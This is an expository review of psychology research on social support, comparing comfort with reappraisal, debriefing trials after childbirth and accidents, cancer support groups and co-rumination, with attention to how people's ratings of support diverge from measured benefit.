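Emotional support sped up recovery more in people who generally liked that kind of support. But people who liked it less still recovered faster when they received it than similar people who did not, so a helper who gave people only the kind of support they preferred would have withheld comfort that was useful to them.

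The same experiment also provides some of the better evidence for ratings. Stressed partners who judged the support adequate by their own standards recovered faster. Their mood may have influenced this judgement, but politeness cannot explain the difference in cortisol. Support that observers saw but the recipient did not report had no special advantage, and recognising the partner's efforts as support seemed to help. That counts against the idea that help works better unnoticed, at least when someone has just been told to talk about a bad experience.

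### Fit with what the person needs

Researchers can ask people what support they want, but what they need is harder to establish. If researchers call support "needed" whenever it turns out to have helped, the theory that needed support helps becomes true by definition. To test it, they have to identify the need without relying on whether the support helped.

In *Matching of received social support with need for support*, Merluzzi, Philip and colleagues (2016) inferred people's need for support from their physical condition, assuming that those more debilitated by cancer needed more. They compared this need with the support people received, and measured benefit by psychological distress. Among people in poor physical condition, those who received little support were more distressed than those who received more. This was true of both emotional and practical support in the 171 patients, but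 only of emotional support in the 118 cancer survivors.

These results suggest that support matters more to people who are seriously ill. They are less useful for deciding which kind to give, because both kinds seemed to help the patients. Everyone also answered only once, so the results can't rule out that very distressed people drove helpers away or overlooked some of their help.

Another approach is to let recipients judge the fit themselves, as in the social support effectiveness model that Kaniasty and van der Meulen describe. In this model, effective support comes in the right amount and is the right type for the problem. It is also easy to get, does not make the recipient feel like a burden, and does not leave them feeling incompetent, blamed or indebted. If a man lends his brother the right sum but keeps mentioning it, the support is the right amount and type but may leave the brother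 feeling indebted.

*Effectiveness of partner social support predicts enduring psychological distress* (Rini, Redd and colleagues, 2011) applied this model to 230 people who had received a stem cell transplant one to three years earlier. Survivors who judged their partner's support more effective were less distressed (p < 0.001), while the amount of support was not reliably related to distress (p = 0.23). Receiving more support made no difference when it was effective (p = 0.90), but when it was ineffective, people who received more of it were substantially more distressed (p = 0.002).

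If that pattern is general, it may help explain why received support looks so weak in surveys that measure only the amount of help, since they count bad help along with good. The pattern also gives a reason to trust people's ratings, because the survivors' judgements of how well the support fitted were related to a benefit, whereas the amount of support was not. But distress may have influenced these judgements too.

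*Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support* (Zee, Bolger and Higgins, 2020) proposes that people under stress particularly need to understand their situation and to feel capable of managing it, which it calls truth and control. A colleague might help the panicking presenter understand the situation by saying that the audience will be a dozen people who mostly care about the budget. Reminding the presenter that they answered harder questions last month helps with control. "That sounds horrible, I'm so sorry" may show more warmth than either, but it doesn't answer the presenter's questions about tomorrow.

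Zee and colleagues tested this in eight studies, including studies of daily life and of support conversations in the laboratory. Support that met the two needs predicted better mood and more motivation, and it did so more strongly than responsiveness, which recipients rated in Maisel and Gable's diary study. People who received this support were also more motivated to do well on a stressful speech, and the more motivated speakers gave better speeches.

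Recipients can give separate ratings of the same conversation for responsiveness ("did you feel cared for?") and for whether they now understand the problem better and feel able to handle it. On this evidence, the second rating is a better guide to mood and motivation, though responsiveness may still be the better guide to how the relationship is going.

But part of the advantage may come from the wording. A person who says that support made them feel able to cope has nearly reported a benefit already, so we would expect them to report more motivation too. The speeches are stronger evidence because a good speech is more than a feeling, but the link to them was indirect. Suppose that a one standard deviation improvement in support raises motivation by 0.3 standard deviations, and that a one standard deviation increase in motivation improves the speech by 0.3. The better support would then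 improve the speech through motivation by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3). An effect that small could be real, but an audience would not notice it.

### How well supported matching is

There is good evidence for matching as a broad principle, but little for the version Cutrona and Russell first proposed. People's mood suffers when they don't get the support they want, and they seem to benefit from help that improves their understanding and confidence. There is much weaker evidence that a helper can choose the right kind of support just by asking whether the event is controllable. Researchers still rely on the model. *How Cancer Online Support Groups Work, for Whom, and in What Circumstances*, a review of online groups, uses it to explain why the effects of support depend on a member's needs. That dependence might also be why some peer groups help only some patients.

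A proper test would randomly assign people with controllable and uncontrollable problems to receive advice or comfort, and measure their distress later. Suppose advice lowered distress by two points for controllable problems but didn't lower it for uncontrollable ones, while comfort lowered it by one point for both. Helpers could then do better by choosing according to the problem than by always giving the same kind of support. But if comfort lowered distress by one point more than advice for both kinds of problem, everyone should get comfort. Cutrona and Suhr studied both kinds of problem, but the spouses chose what support to give, and the outcome was a rating of that support rather than later distress.

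Ratings may even bias such a test against advice. *When support is needed*, a study of an online forum for people with alcohol problems, used members' expressions of gratitude as a sign of which support was useful. The paper notes as a limitation that advice, or a new way of looking at the problem, may bring little immediate gratification even if it proves useful later.

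## Comfort compared with a new way of seeing the event

A friend can comfort someone who is upset by expressing sympathy and telling them that their feelings make sense, or can offer another view of the event, which is called reappraisal. Research papers call the first socio-affective support and the second cognitive support. If the panicking presenter's talk goes badly, one colleague might say that it must have been awful to stand up there. Another might point out that most of the audience only wanted the budget figure and got it.

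People usually prefer comfort, but reappraisal reduced distress more in several experiments. These experiments are small, and comfort does better in a separate line of research.

### Two prewritten replies

Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, asked people to write for 15 minutes about the most stressful event in their current lives. They randomly assigned half to let go and explore their deepest emotions, and half to look for challenges, opportunities and positive consequences. Participants then received a comforting reply, a reappraisal reply or no reply. They believed another participant had read their story, but the replies were prewritten and identical within each group. The analysis covered 115 people, most of them undergraduates.

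In the comforting reply, the supposed reader called the story impressive, said the experience must have been intense, mentioned a similar experience of their own, and claimed to understand its impact. In the reappraisal reply, the reader admired how the writer had handled the situation, stressed the importance of learning from such experiences, and predicted that the writer would cope better next time.

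Batenburg and Das expected each reply to work best when it matched the writing, so comfort should have suited the people who had just poured out their emotions. Instead, those people felt best after the reappraisal reply:

| After emotional writing (1-to-5 scales) | Reappraisal reply | Comforting reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1.64 | 2.35 | 2.19 |
| Symptoms such as headache | 1.30 | 1.86 | 1.69 |

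Negative emotion was reliably lower after reappraisal than after comfort (p = 0.006) or no reply (p = 0.037), but did not reliably differ between comfort and no reply. Among people who had already written about the event in a more positive light, the replies made no detectable difference, perhaps because they had already reappraised it themselves.

Everyone who got a reply also rated how appropriate, pleasant and supportive it was. The average ratings were almost equal, at 3.21 for comfort and 3.17 for reappraisal, and individual ratings were unrelated to negative emotion (r = 0.09). If people had given higher ratings to replies that made them feel better, this correlation would have been negative. With about 75 raters, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.14 and 0.31, so a weak negative correlation is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

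The ratings therefore did not reflect the benefit, though they did not favour the less effective reply. But people found the comforting reply more soothing, comforting and validating (2.94 against 2.37), so anyone choosing between the two replies by how comforting people found them would have picked the less effective one. People also felt slightly closer to the comforting reply's supposed author, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.073).

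Each group had only about 18 emotional writers, a small sample for such a large difference. Batenburg and Das also used a single text for each kind of reply, and the reappraisal text began with a compliment, so the praise may have helped more than the new perspective. They measured emotion only once, after the reply, so they would have missed any differences that already existed between the groups. The evidence that the reply's effect depended on the kind of writing weakened (from p = 0.028 to p = 0.059) when they adjusted for how serious the events were. They also did not follow the participants up, so the advantage of reappraisal may have faded within hours.

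### Talking and getting over it

Most people think that just talking about an upsetting experience helps them get over it, and some debriefing sessions after disasters are based on the same idea. In *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects*, Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004) describe a survey in which 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief, and almost none disagreed.

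Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, tested this in two experiments. They compared people who talked about their emotions with people who described only the facts, discussed a different emotional event, talked about something trivial, or did not talk at all. The emotional impact of the event fell over time in every group, and it fell no faster among those who had talked about their emotions, whether measured after a few days or after two months. Yet these people reported more benefit from the session than the others did.

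One explanation is that people credit the conversation with a recovery that would have happened anyway. If someone's distress falls from 8 to 5 in the week after a long talk, they can't tell that it would have fallen to 5 without the talk.

They may also have had other benefits in mind. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reports that people in these experiments particularly mentioned understanding the event better and feeling closer to the listener. Both benefits are worth having, and people may well have been right about them. But an answer that is mostly about closeness doesn't show whether talking speeds recovery.

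Thinking about what an event means may not be enough either. Zech and colleagues describe an experiment in which 127 psychology students each interviewed someone about a recent upsetting event. Some interviewers focused on the facts, some on feelings, some on what the event meant, and some did not steer the conversation. A week later, the type of interview had made no difference to the event's emotional impact. This counts slightly against the view that people recover by changing how they see things, though asking someone what an event means is very different from offering them a better interpretation.

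Talking sometimes seems to help by itself. Nils and Rimé mention two earlier experiments in which people watched an upsetting film, and those who then talked about it felt less stressed or more positive when they saw it again 48 hours later. The results for real events are less clear. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of mind or ties that bind*, note that only a few studies have looked at sharing soon after an event, with mixed results. In *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, a study of daily life, people felt slightly more positive at times when they had shared more (an average correlation of 0.10), but no less negative (0.00).

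### Warm and detached listeners

If talking alone does little, the listener's response may matter more. Nils and Rimé tested this by telling listeners how to behave. Eighty-nine psychology students each brought a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. The visitor watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film that included interviews with victims of child prostitution, hidden-camera footage of cruelty at livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes.

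The researchers had asked some students to be warm and sympathetic and others to stay emotionally detached. Half of each group also had to present the film more hopefully, for example by pointing out that the footage had helped to close the livestock markets and that people also search for vaccines and set up charities such as Doctors Without Borders.

Two days later, the visitors watched the film again and answered the same questions. This time they also rated how much the conversation had helped. These are the averages for the four groups:

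| | Comfort and reappraisal | Comfort only | Reappraisal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, right after talking (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset by the film, two days later (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the listener, right after talking (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Rated benefit of the conversation, two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

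Across the groups, reappraisal lowered people's upset by about 0.9 points at first and 1.4 points two days later. Comfort raised upset by about 0.8 points at first and had no reliable effect two days later. Comforted visitors felt closer to the listener and less lonely immediately after the conversation, but these effects had also faded by the second visit.

Visitors rated the conversation higher with a warm listener (4.51 on average) than with a detached one (3.96), though the difference fell short of conventional statistical significance (p < 0.10). Two of the three questions behind this rating were whether the conversation had made the person feel better and whether it had reduced their negative feelings. However, the measures of upset and negative emotion showed no sign that comfort had reduced negative feelings.

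People who got only comfort rated the conversation slightly higher than people who got only reappraisal, even though they were almost two points more upset by the film. This looks more like a preference for the less helpful response than anything Batenburg and Das found. But the ratings differed by only 0.24 points between groups of 20, which could easily be chance. People gave these ratings two days after the conversation, and even then reappraisal was not the clear favourite.

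This test favoured reappraisal because the film was about other people's suffering and the listeners had real good news to offer about it. Someone whose marriage has just ended may have no good news comparable to the closing of the livestock markets. Visitors who had heard the hopeful points may also have felt that they ought to report being less upset. Comfort may have seemed good for closeness because it was compared with something so odd, a close friend showing no sympathy after a film about concentration camps.

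Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues that produced a similar result with a different kind of listener. People who discussed an upsetting film with someone who challenged their perspective recovered better than people who did not talk, but those who talked to a supportive listener recovered no better than people who did not talk.

*When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2019) also points in this direction. During online chats, researchers prompted some people to look at a bad experience from a broader perspective and others to go back over the upsetting details. The first group reported less negative emotion and a stronger sense of closure. But the experiment compared a broader perspective with retelling, so it shows little about comfort. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference arose because the broader perspective helped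 and how much because retelling hurt.

In *Support provision in a digitalized world*, Pauw (2023) reviewed research on sharing emotions online, including with virtual agents, and concluded that the outcome depends on how responsive the listener is, whatever the channel. But some channels make certain kinds of response easier.

### Rimé's account of emotional sharing

The psychologist Bernard Rimé has a theory of why people might want comfort even if reappraisal helps them more. He starts by observing that people talk about 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences, usually on the day they happen and often to several people.

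In Rimé's account, an event upsets people when it blocks a goal or contradicts something they believed. The presenter, for example, wanted to impress the audience and believed that preparing well would be enough. The memory of the talk stays upsetting for as long as the presenter sees the event in the same way. Retelling the story brings back the same interpretation, and with it the same feelings. This would explain why the comforted visitors were more upset right after talking to a sympathetic listener, who encouraged them to dwell on the film without changing how they saw it.

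Distress also makes people want to be close to others. Rimé traces this need to early attachment, the bond between an infant and its caregiver. Comfort meets the need directly, so it brings quick relief, which people then mistake for recovery. When the relief wears off a few hours later, the memory still hurts and they want to talk again. Two friends can go over the same problem many times this way, feeling closer each time without getting over it.

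To recover, the presenter has to change something that keeps the memory painful. They might give up the goal of impressing everyone, accept that a well-prepared talk can still go badly, or come to see the talk as a minor setback. Rimé thinks people are rarely open to this soon after an event, while they are still attached to the goal they missed. He therefore suggests that listeners offer comfort first and leave reappraisal until later, perhaps for another conversation.

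More recent work supports parts of this account. In *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019) conclude that sharing an emotion can bring some benefits without others, and that the listener's response determines which ones people get. They also cite the film experiment as evidence that reappraisal makes people feel lonelier, but Nils and Rimé found no effect of reappraisal on loneliness. A listener who offers a new perspective may therefore lose less goodwill than the review implies.

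But one of Rimé's assumptions has not held up well. *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* studied people sharing their emotions in eight-minute conversations. People with stronger emotions wanted more comfort, as the researchers had expected, but they also wanted more reappraisal, where the researchers had expected less.

### Which responses people prefer

The most detailed evidence on what people prefer comes from imagined conversations. In *Sense or sensibility?*, Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2017) asked 276 people to imagine being in an upsetting situation and telling a friend about it on the phone. Each person then rated four possible replies: comfort, reappraisal, comfort followed by reappraisal, and reappraisal followed by comfort. A second study of 187 people used new situations and replies.

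In both studies people liked reappraisal on its own least, especially in situations that involved sadness or anger. But in the second study, people who imagined finding a suspicious birthmark preferred any reply that included reappraisal to comfort alone. Pauw and colleagues suggest that worried people are more open to a new perspective because they don't yet know how things will turn out, whereas sad and angry people are surer of what has happened.

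Some of the reappraisal replies were also rather tactless. In one scenario, the participant's friend had died by suicide, and the reply began "At least you know that this is what she wanted". Many people would dislike that reply, whatever they thought of reappraisal in general. None of the participants were actually in distress, so the studies can't show that the replies people preferred would have helped them less.

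People had clear preferences here, but Batenburg and Das found almost identical ratings. This may be because these participants saw all four replies, while each of Batenburg and Das's participants saw only one. Someone may be happy with a thoughtful reappraisal until they see a warmer reply. If so, asking people to choose between replies, as the developers of reward models usually do, may favour comfort more than asking them to rate a single reply. The two experiments differed in many other ways, though, so this is only a guess.

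Listeners may make the imbalance worse. In the first experiment in *I hear you (not)* (2018), 187 people told an imaginary friend on camera about a relationship that worried them. Those asked to seek comfort mentioned more emotions, while those asked to seek a different perspective talked more about how they saw the situation. In two further experiments, listeners did not pick up on this difference and assumed that speakers mainly wanted comfort, whatever they actually wanted.

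Offering comfort may also make the helper more popular. Rimé and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users in which those who offered reassurance or comfort tended to gain followers, while those who offered reappraisal tended not to. Gaining followers is a crude measure of how people rate support, and the new followers usually include onlookers as well as the person in trouble.

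### The case for comfort

Comfort looks more helpful in a large body of communication research. Much of this research builds on the work of Brant Burleson, who studied person-centred messages. A message is more person-centred the more explicitly it acknowledges a distressed person's feelings, elaborates on them and treats them as legitimate. A highly person-centred reply to the presenter would be, "You worked on this for weeks, so of course it stings. What was the worst part?" Telling them that it was only a talk and they should get over it would not be person-centred at all.

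High and Dillard's 2012 meta-analysis of this research found that more person-centred messages were rated higher and eased distress more. If that is right, ratings and benefits match on the most important difference between supportive messages, which is how person-centred they are.

The evidence on distress is weaker than the evidence on ratings, though. Batenburg and Das point out that most earlier studies of support messages asked people how helpful a message was, or how much better it had made them feel. Answers to the first question are ratings. Researchers call answers to the second self-reported improvement, and much of the evidence that person-centred messages ease distress consists of these answers. They are closer to a measure of benefit than ratings are, but they still depend on people's own judgement of what the conversation did for them. When Nils and Rimé asked a very similar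 question, comforted people tended to give higher answers although they were no less upset.

How helpful a message appears also depends on what it is compared with. If a dismissive message makes people feel worse and a person-centred one leaves them feeling the same, the person-centred one will look helpful by comparison. Batenburg and Das compared their comforting message with no reply and found no detectable benefit. But they had deliberately made their two replies equally person-centred, so their experiment compared two considerate replies and doesn't contradict the finding that considerate replies work better than dismissive ones.

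Evidence that does not rely on self-reports also suggests that comfort can help. In the study of dating couples described earlier, stress hormones fell faster after emotional support, even in people who did not particularly like it. Batenburg and Das also cite a public-speaking study in which talking about feelings was associated with less fear of speaking, but not with higher ratings of how supportive the conversation was. The ratings in that study did not reflect a benefit of emotional talk, so people do not always overrate comfort.

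Burleson's theory also resembles Rimé's. In 1998 he and Daena Goldsmith argued that comforting conversations relieve distress by helping people reappraise the event. A good listener gets the presenter to talk through what happened, and the presenter may then realise that the worst part was one awkward question. Burleson's listeners help people find a new perspective themselves rather than supplying one, as Rimé's do. On this view, comfort fails when it offers only sympathy, as the comforting text in Batenburg and Das's experiment did. Its supposed author claimed to understand the writer but asked no questions.

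### Comfort before reappraisal

There is little direct evidence for the popular compromise that comfort makes people willing to accept a new perspective. The idea is plausible, though, since someone who feels dismissed will probably argue with a new perspective instead of considering it.

If comfort prepared people for reappraisal, reappraisal should have helped Nils and Rimé's participants more when the listener was also warm. Two days later, reappraisal had lowered upset by 1.06 points with a warm listener and by 1.72 points with a detached one. The difference is in the opposite direction, but with only about 20 people in each group, it is too uncertain to be strong evidence against the theory. Comfort could have increased the effect of reappraisal by more than a point or reduced it by more than two.

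Batenburg and Das found that reappraisal worked without comfort in people who had just been writing about their deepest emotions. This may not count against the theory, because almost two-thirds of the participants had written about events that were about a year old or older, and they had had plenty of time to receive comfort from other people. Neither experiment tested Rimé's recommendation to wait hours or days after a fresh upset before offering a new perspective.

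The preference studies offer only limited support for putting comfort first. In the first study, people preferred comfort followed by reappraisal to the reverse, but this preference came mainly from a scenario about a generally bad day. The second study left out that scenario and found no overall difference between the two orders.

The evidence for combining comfort and reappraisal is better than the evidence for any particular order. In the imagined conversations, adding comfort to a reappraisal generally raised its rating to about the level of comfort alone. In Nils and Rimé's study, visitors who got both rated the conversation highest on average, and were about a point less upset two days later than those who got only comfort. A colleague could tell the presenter that anyone would feel bad after an afternoon like that, and then mention that two people had asked for the slides.

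Grief and anger are harder cases. People who imagined a friend's suicide preferred comfort alone to any reply that included reappraisal. So did people in the first study who imagined missing a job interview because a friend returned their car late. They might still have felt better a week later if someone had helped them see the friend's side, but they would probably have rated that person lower.

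## Debriefing sessions and support groups that participants praised

Many hospitals and employers have offered people a chance to talk after a frightening event, believing that talking brings relief. In a debriefing, usually a single session soon after the event, a professional encourages someone to go over what happened and how they felt. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) traces the practice to efforts to keep up soldiers' morale straight after combat. It spread to civilian life in the 1980s and became compulsory for some bank employees and police officers.

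Researchers have since tested debriefing in randomised trials that lasted months or years. In a few, they also asked participants what they thought of the session.

### Debriefing after a difficult birth

*Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial of 1,041 women in Melbourne who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction. Before the women left hospital, midwives offered half of them, chosen at random, up to an hour to talk about the birth and any worries they had about it. The other half received usual care. Both groups got a leaflet about where mothers could find help.

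Six months later, 917 women returned a questionnaire about their health and their time in hospital. The researchers also asked the debriefed women about the session, which 43% called very helpful, 51% helpful and only 6% unhelpful. The two groups' other answers looked like this:

| Six months after the birth | Debriefed | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Probably depressed, according to a standard questionnaire | 17% | 14% |
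| Said depression had been a problem since the birth | 28% | 22% |
| Very happy with their hospital care | 29% | 28% |
| Very unhappy with their hospital care | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the second comes close. Small and colleagues had hoped to cut depression by a third. Their results are compatible with a true rate of about 12.8% to 23% among debriefed women, compared with 14.4% under usual care. Even if the true rate were 12.8%, midwives would have had to debrief about sixty women to prevent one case of depression.

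Debriefed women also reported more trouble with work and daily activities because of emotional problems (they scored 73 against 79, where higher is better). This was the only clear difference among eight health measures, so it is weak evidence of harm.

These women rated the session six months afterwards, in the same questionnaire that measured their depression, and nearly all of them still called it helpful. Asking people later can sometimes correct a rating given too early, but it did not do so here.

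In *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006) contacted the women again four to six years after the birth. Just over half replied. The two groups did not differ in depression or general health, which makes lasting harm less likely but also shows no sign of a benefit.

A larger trial in Perth used a more structured session and measured depression more carefully. Priest, Henderson and colleagues (2003), in *Stress debriefing after childbirth*, studied 1,745 women who had given birth to healthy babies. Trained midwives took half of them through a fixed series of topics, from the labour to coping with early parenting. Psychologists who did not know which women had been through the session later interviewed 482 participants. About 18% of each group became depressed within a year.

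Two-thirds of the debriefed women in Perth rated the session moderately or greatly helpful, 23% minimally helpful and 10% not at all helpful. They were less enthusiastic than the women in Melbourne, perhaps because the midwives followed a script or because the women could choose a lukewarm answer.

Of the six trials of debriefing after childbirth that Small, Lumley and Toomey count, the two smallest found a benefit. Both had unusually high rates of depression in the comparison group (55% and 32%), and one included only women who had feared death or serious injury during labour. *Effectiveness of midwife-led brief counseling intervention on post-traumatic stress disorder* later tested the counselling method from that trial on 90 women who had had a traumatic birth. Half of them, chosen at random, received one session within 72 hours of the birth and another by telephone four to six weeks later.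 After three months, their symptoms of trauma, depression and anxiety had improved more than those of women who received routine care. Talking to a midwife may therefore help women who are already traumatised, particularly if the midwife follows up, but the trials that suggest this are small.

### Accident victims three years later

Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed people who had been in an Oxford hospital after a road accident. Half of them, chosen at random, had received an hour of debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident. They went over the accident in detail, talked about their feelings, and were told that talking about it was better than suppressing it. Three years later, 61 of the original 106 patients took part in the follow-up. The debriefed patients reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and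 more trouble with everyday life than the others.

Patients who had been most distressed at the start, with frequent intrusive memories of the accident and a strong urge to avoid reminders of it, fared worst after debriefing. They still had symptoms three years later, whereas similarly distressed patients who weren't debriefed recovered to about the same level as everyone else. Debriefing made no difference to these symptoms among patients who had been less distressed at first.

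This result is worrying because a hospital would probably be most eager to offer help to the most distressed patients. But it comes from only about 17 people, and those who were debriefed had worse injuries, although the difference in outcomes remained at least borderline significant after adjustment for injuries. The pain result is another reason for caution, because an hour of conversation seems unlikely to cause pain three years later. The groups may have differed physically in ways that the injury scores missed.

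Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They focused mainly on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a traumatic event and avoid reminders of it. Debriefing did not reduce PTSD, depression or anxiety. In one trial with burns patients, the odds of PTSD after 13 months were about 2.5 times as high in the debriefed group, though its members also had more severe burns.

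The review offers several possible explanations for harm. Debriefing makes people relive the event vividly but only once, whereas therapies that use reliving repeat it until the distress fades. Warning people about common symptoms may lead them to expect those symptoms. Some people also cope well by putting the event out of their minds, and debriefing may interfere with this.

Debriefed people also had about twice the odds of dropping out of the trials (odds ratio 1.97). Ratings collected at the end would therefore include fewer people who disliked the session enough to leave. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop and that client satisfaction is not a substitute for evidence.

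Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies both consider the evidence insufficient to recommend debriefing for preventing PTSD. In *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019) found some benefits from multiple-session programmes, but the evidence was too uncertain for them to recommend these for everyone who goes through a traumatic event. Rose and colleagues prefer to look for people who develop symptoms and treat them.

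Debriefing is nevertheless still used in maternity care. *Single-session visuospatial task procedure to prevent childbirth-related posttraumatic stress disorder*, a trial of an alternative, describes midwife-led debriefing as the main technique for preventing PTSD after childbirth. It may have lasted partly because it is popular with the women who receive it.

### Support groups for women with breast cancer

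*Social Support and Adjustment to Cancer*, a review by Helgeson and Cohen, found that emotional support was the kind cancer patients most wanted and the kind most strongly associated with good adjustment. But the evidence for discussion groups meant to provide emotional support was unconvincing, and groups that provided information seemed to work at least as well.

In *Education and peer discussion group interventions and adjustment to breast cancer*, Helgeson, Cohen and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned 312 women with breast cancer to education, peer discussion, both or neither. The groups had 8 to 12 women each and met over eight weeks. The education groups gave women information meant to increase their control over the experience of being ill, while the peer discussion groups encouraged them to express their feelings.

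Women in the education groups adjusted better, straight after the programme and six months later. Peer discussion did not help, and there were some signs that it did harm. Changes in self-esteem, body image and intrusive thoughts about the illness could explain the effects. A three-year follow-up, *Long-term effects of educational and peer discussion group interventions* (2001), had results consistent with those at six months.

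Helgeson and colleagues (2000), in *Group support interventions for women with breast cancer*, analysed the physical and mental functioning of 230 women. Peer discussion helped women who lacked support from their partner or doctor, but harmed those who already had a lot of it. This fits the idea that support should match what the person needs.

It is less obvious why the group would harm a woman who has good support at home. Perhaps she gains little from having more people listen to her, but still has to hear other women's fears about a disease she also has. If those fears stay with her, she may think about her own cancer more often.

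Asking patients to support one another can also backfire online. The ASCO Post describes a trial of internet support groups for 183 women with breast cancer who were already anxious or depressed. Some groups gave members structured opportunities to help and encourage each other, and these women ended up with worse anxiety and depression than women in ordinary online groups.

Other forms of peer support have done better. *How effective is peer-to-peer support in cancer patients and survivors?*, a systematic review, includes a trial of 207 women who carried a gene mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer. Trained volunteers with the same mutation called half of them six times over four months, and these women's distress fell more than that of the women who received usual care.

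People can also be right when they praise a programme. In *A Peer-Led, Nurse-Involved Blended Online and Offline Peer Support Program (PNO2PSP)*, a randomised trial in breast cancer, participants told interviewers that peer support had eased their anxiety and fear, and the programme did reduce their distress. But the women in Melbourne were at least as positive about a session that had no detectable benefit.

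### Why people praise a session that did not help

People often recover without help, and most sessions in these trials took place when distress was probably near its peak. Rose and colleagues describe a trial in which 236 people received one of two kinds of debriefing, or none, within two weeks of a traumatic event. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. The debriefed participants could easily have credited the session with their improvement, as people in Zech and Rimé's experiments may have done after talking about their emotions.

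The Melbourne figures show how easy this mistake is to make. Six months after the birth, about 83% of the debriefed women were not depressed, compared with 86% of those who had received usual care. A debriefed woman who felt well might reasonably give the midwife some of the credit, because she could not compare herself with the women who had not been debriefed. Similarly, a chatbot user who feels calmer after a conversation cannot compare themselves with people who did not have one.

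Gratitude may also raise ratings. A midwife had given each woman her full attention for up to an hour, and it might have felt ungracious to call that unhelpful. The researchers also asked both groups about their hospital care. If the session had greatly improved the women's time in hospital, we might expect debriefed women to be happier with their care overall, but the two groups differed by only one percentage point. One hour may have affected overall satisfaction much less than an operation and several days on a ward did. Still, the small difference makes the debriefed group's 94% approval of the session look much less impressive.

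People may also value a programme more because of the effort they have put into it. Someone who has attended a support group for eight weeks has a motive to believe that it was worthwhile. Effort probably explains less of the praise in Melbourne, where the women had a short session before they went home. These trials were not designed to separate the effects of effort, gratitude and natural recovery, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

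### People who may have benefited

A programme with no average effect may still have helped some people. If debriefing prevented depression in five women out of a hundred and caused it in five others, the debriefed and control groups in a trial would have the same rate of depression. Something similar seems to have happened in the peer discussion groups, which helped women who lacked support and harmed women who had plenty.

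Ratings could be used to identify the people who benefited if those people gave higher ratings than the rest. Small and colleagues did not report whether women who called the session very helpful were less depressed than those who called it merely helpful. But 81 debriefed women scored as depressed, while only 26 called the session unhelpful and four did not answer that question, so at least 51 depressed women called it helpful or very helpful. Some of them might have been worse off without it. And if depressed women did give lower ratings, depression might just have made them harsher judges.

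The sessions may also have helped the women in ways the researchers did not measure. A mother might call a session helpful because she learned why the doctors had used forceps, or because someone listened to her describe a frightening night. *Postnatal debriefing* recommends that maternity services consider offering women a chance to talk so they can understand their experience of giving birth. Priest and colleagues suggest that debriefing may have a role in how women naturally come to terms with a birth, even though it did not prevent depression.

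That would be a good reason to offer the conversation to women who want it, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent depression. Researchers could easily test this by asking women in both groups whether they understood what had happened during the birth and whether they still had unanswered questions.

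## Friends who go over the same problem again and again

A debriefing usually happens once, but most people talk about their problems with the same few friends for years. A conversation that is harmless the first time might do harm if the same two people have it every evening.

Psychologists call one version of this habit co-rumination, in which two people keep discussing a problem, speculate about its causes and what might go wrong next, and dwell on how bad it makes them feel. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas in the Relation between Co-Rumination* gives the example of friends who repeatedly dissect a girl's fight with her boyfriend. If she tells a friend about the fight, cries a little, and then changes the subject, she is just confiding. It becomes co-rumination when the two of them reread his messages over the next two days for signs that he wants to leave her, and keep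 coming back to how humiliated she felt.

### Closer friends with more symptoms

Amanda Rose (not the Rose who reviewed debriefing) introduced the idea of co-rumination in 2002. She gave questionnaires to 608 pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, aged roughly 8 to 15. Pupils who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more signs of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys. Calmes and Roberts wrote in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (2008) that this difference helped explain why the girls were both more satisfied with their friendships and more distressed.

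Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) then surveyed 813 pupils in the same four grades twice, six months apart. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start had closer friendships six months later, but also more depression and anxiety, even after accounting for their initial levels. Among boys, co-rumination predicted only better friendships. A girl could therefore be right that these talks helped her friendship while her symptoms got worse.

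Symptoms also predicted more co-rumination later, which suggests a feedback loop. A girl who feels worse has more to talk about, and the talk may make her feel worse still. The friendship may keep the loop going, because the talks also build trust and intimacy. *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination* (Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) describes these as rewards that reinforce the habit.

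Co-rumination may harm the listener too. In *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* (2012), Schwartz-Mette and Rose followed 274 pairs of friends for six months and found that depressive symptoms spread from one friend to the other. Co-rumination helped explain the spread, but ordinary confiding did not. Someone rating the support they had wanted from a friend would have had no reason to mention this effect on the listener.

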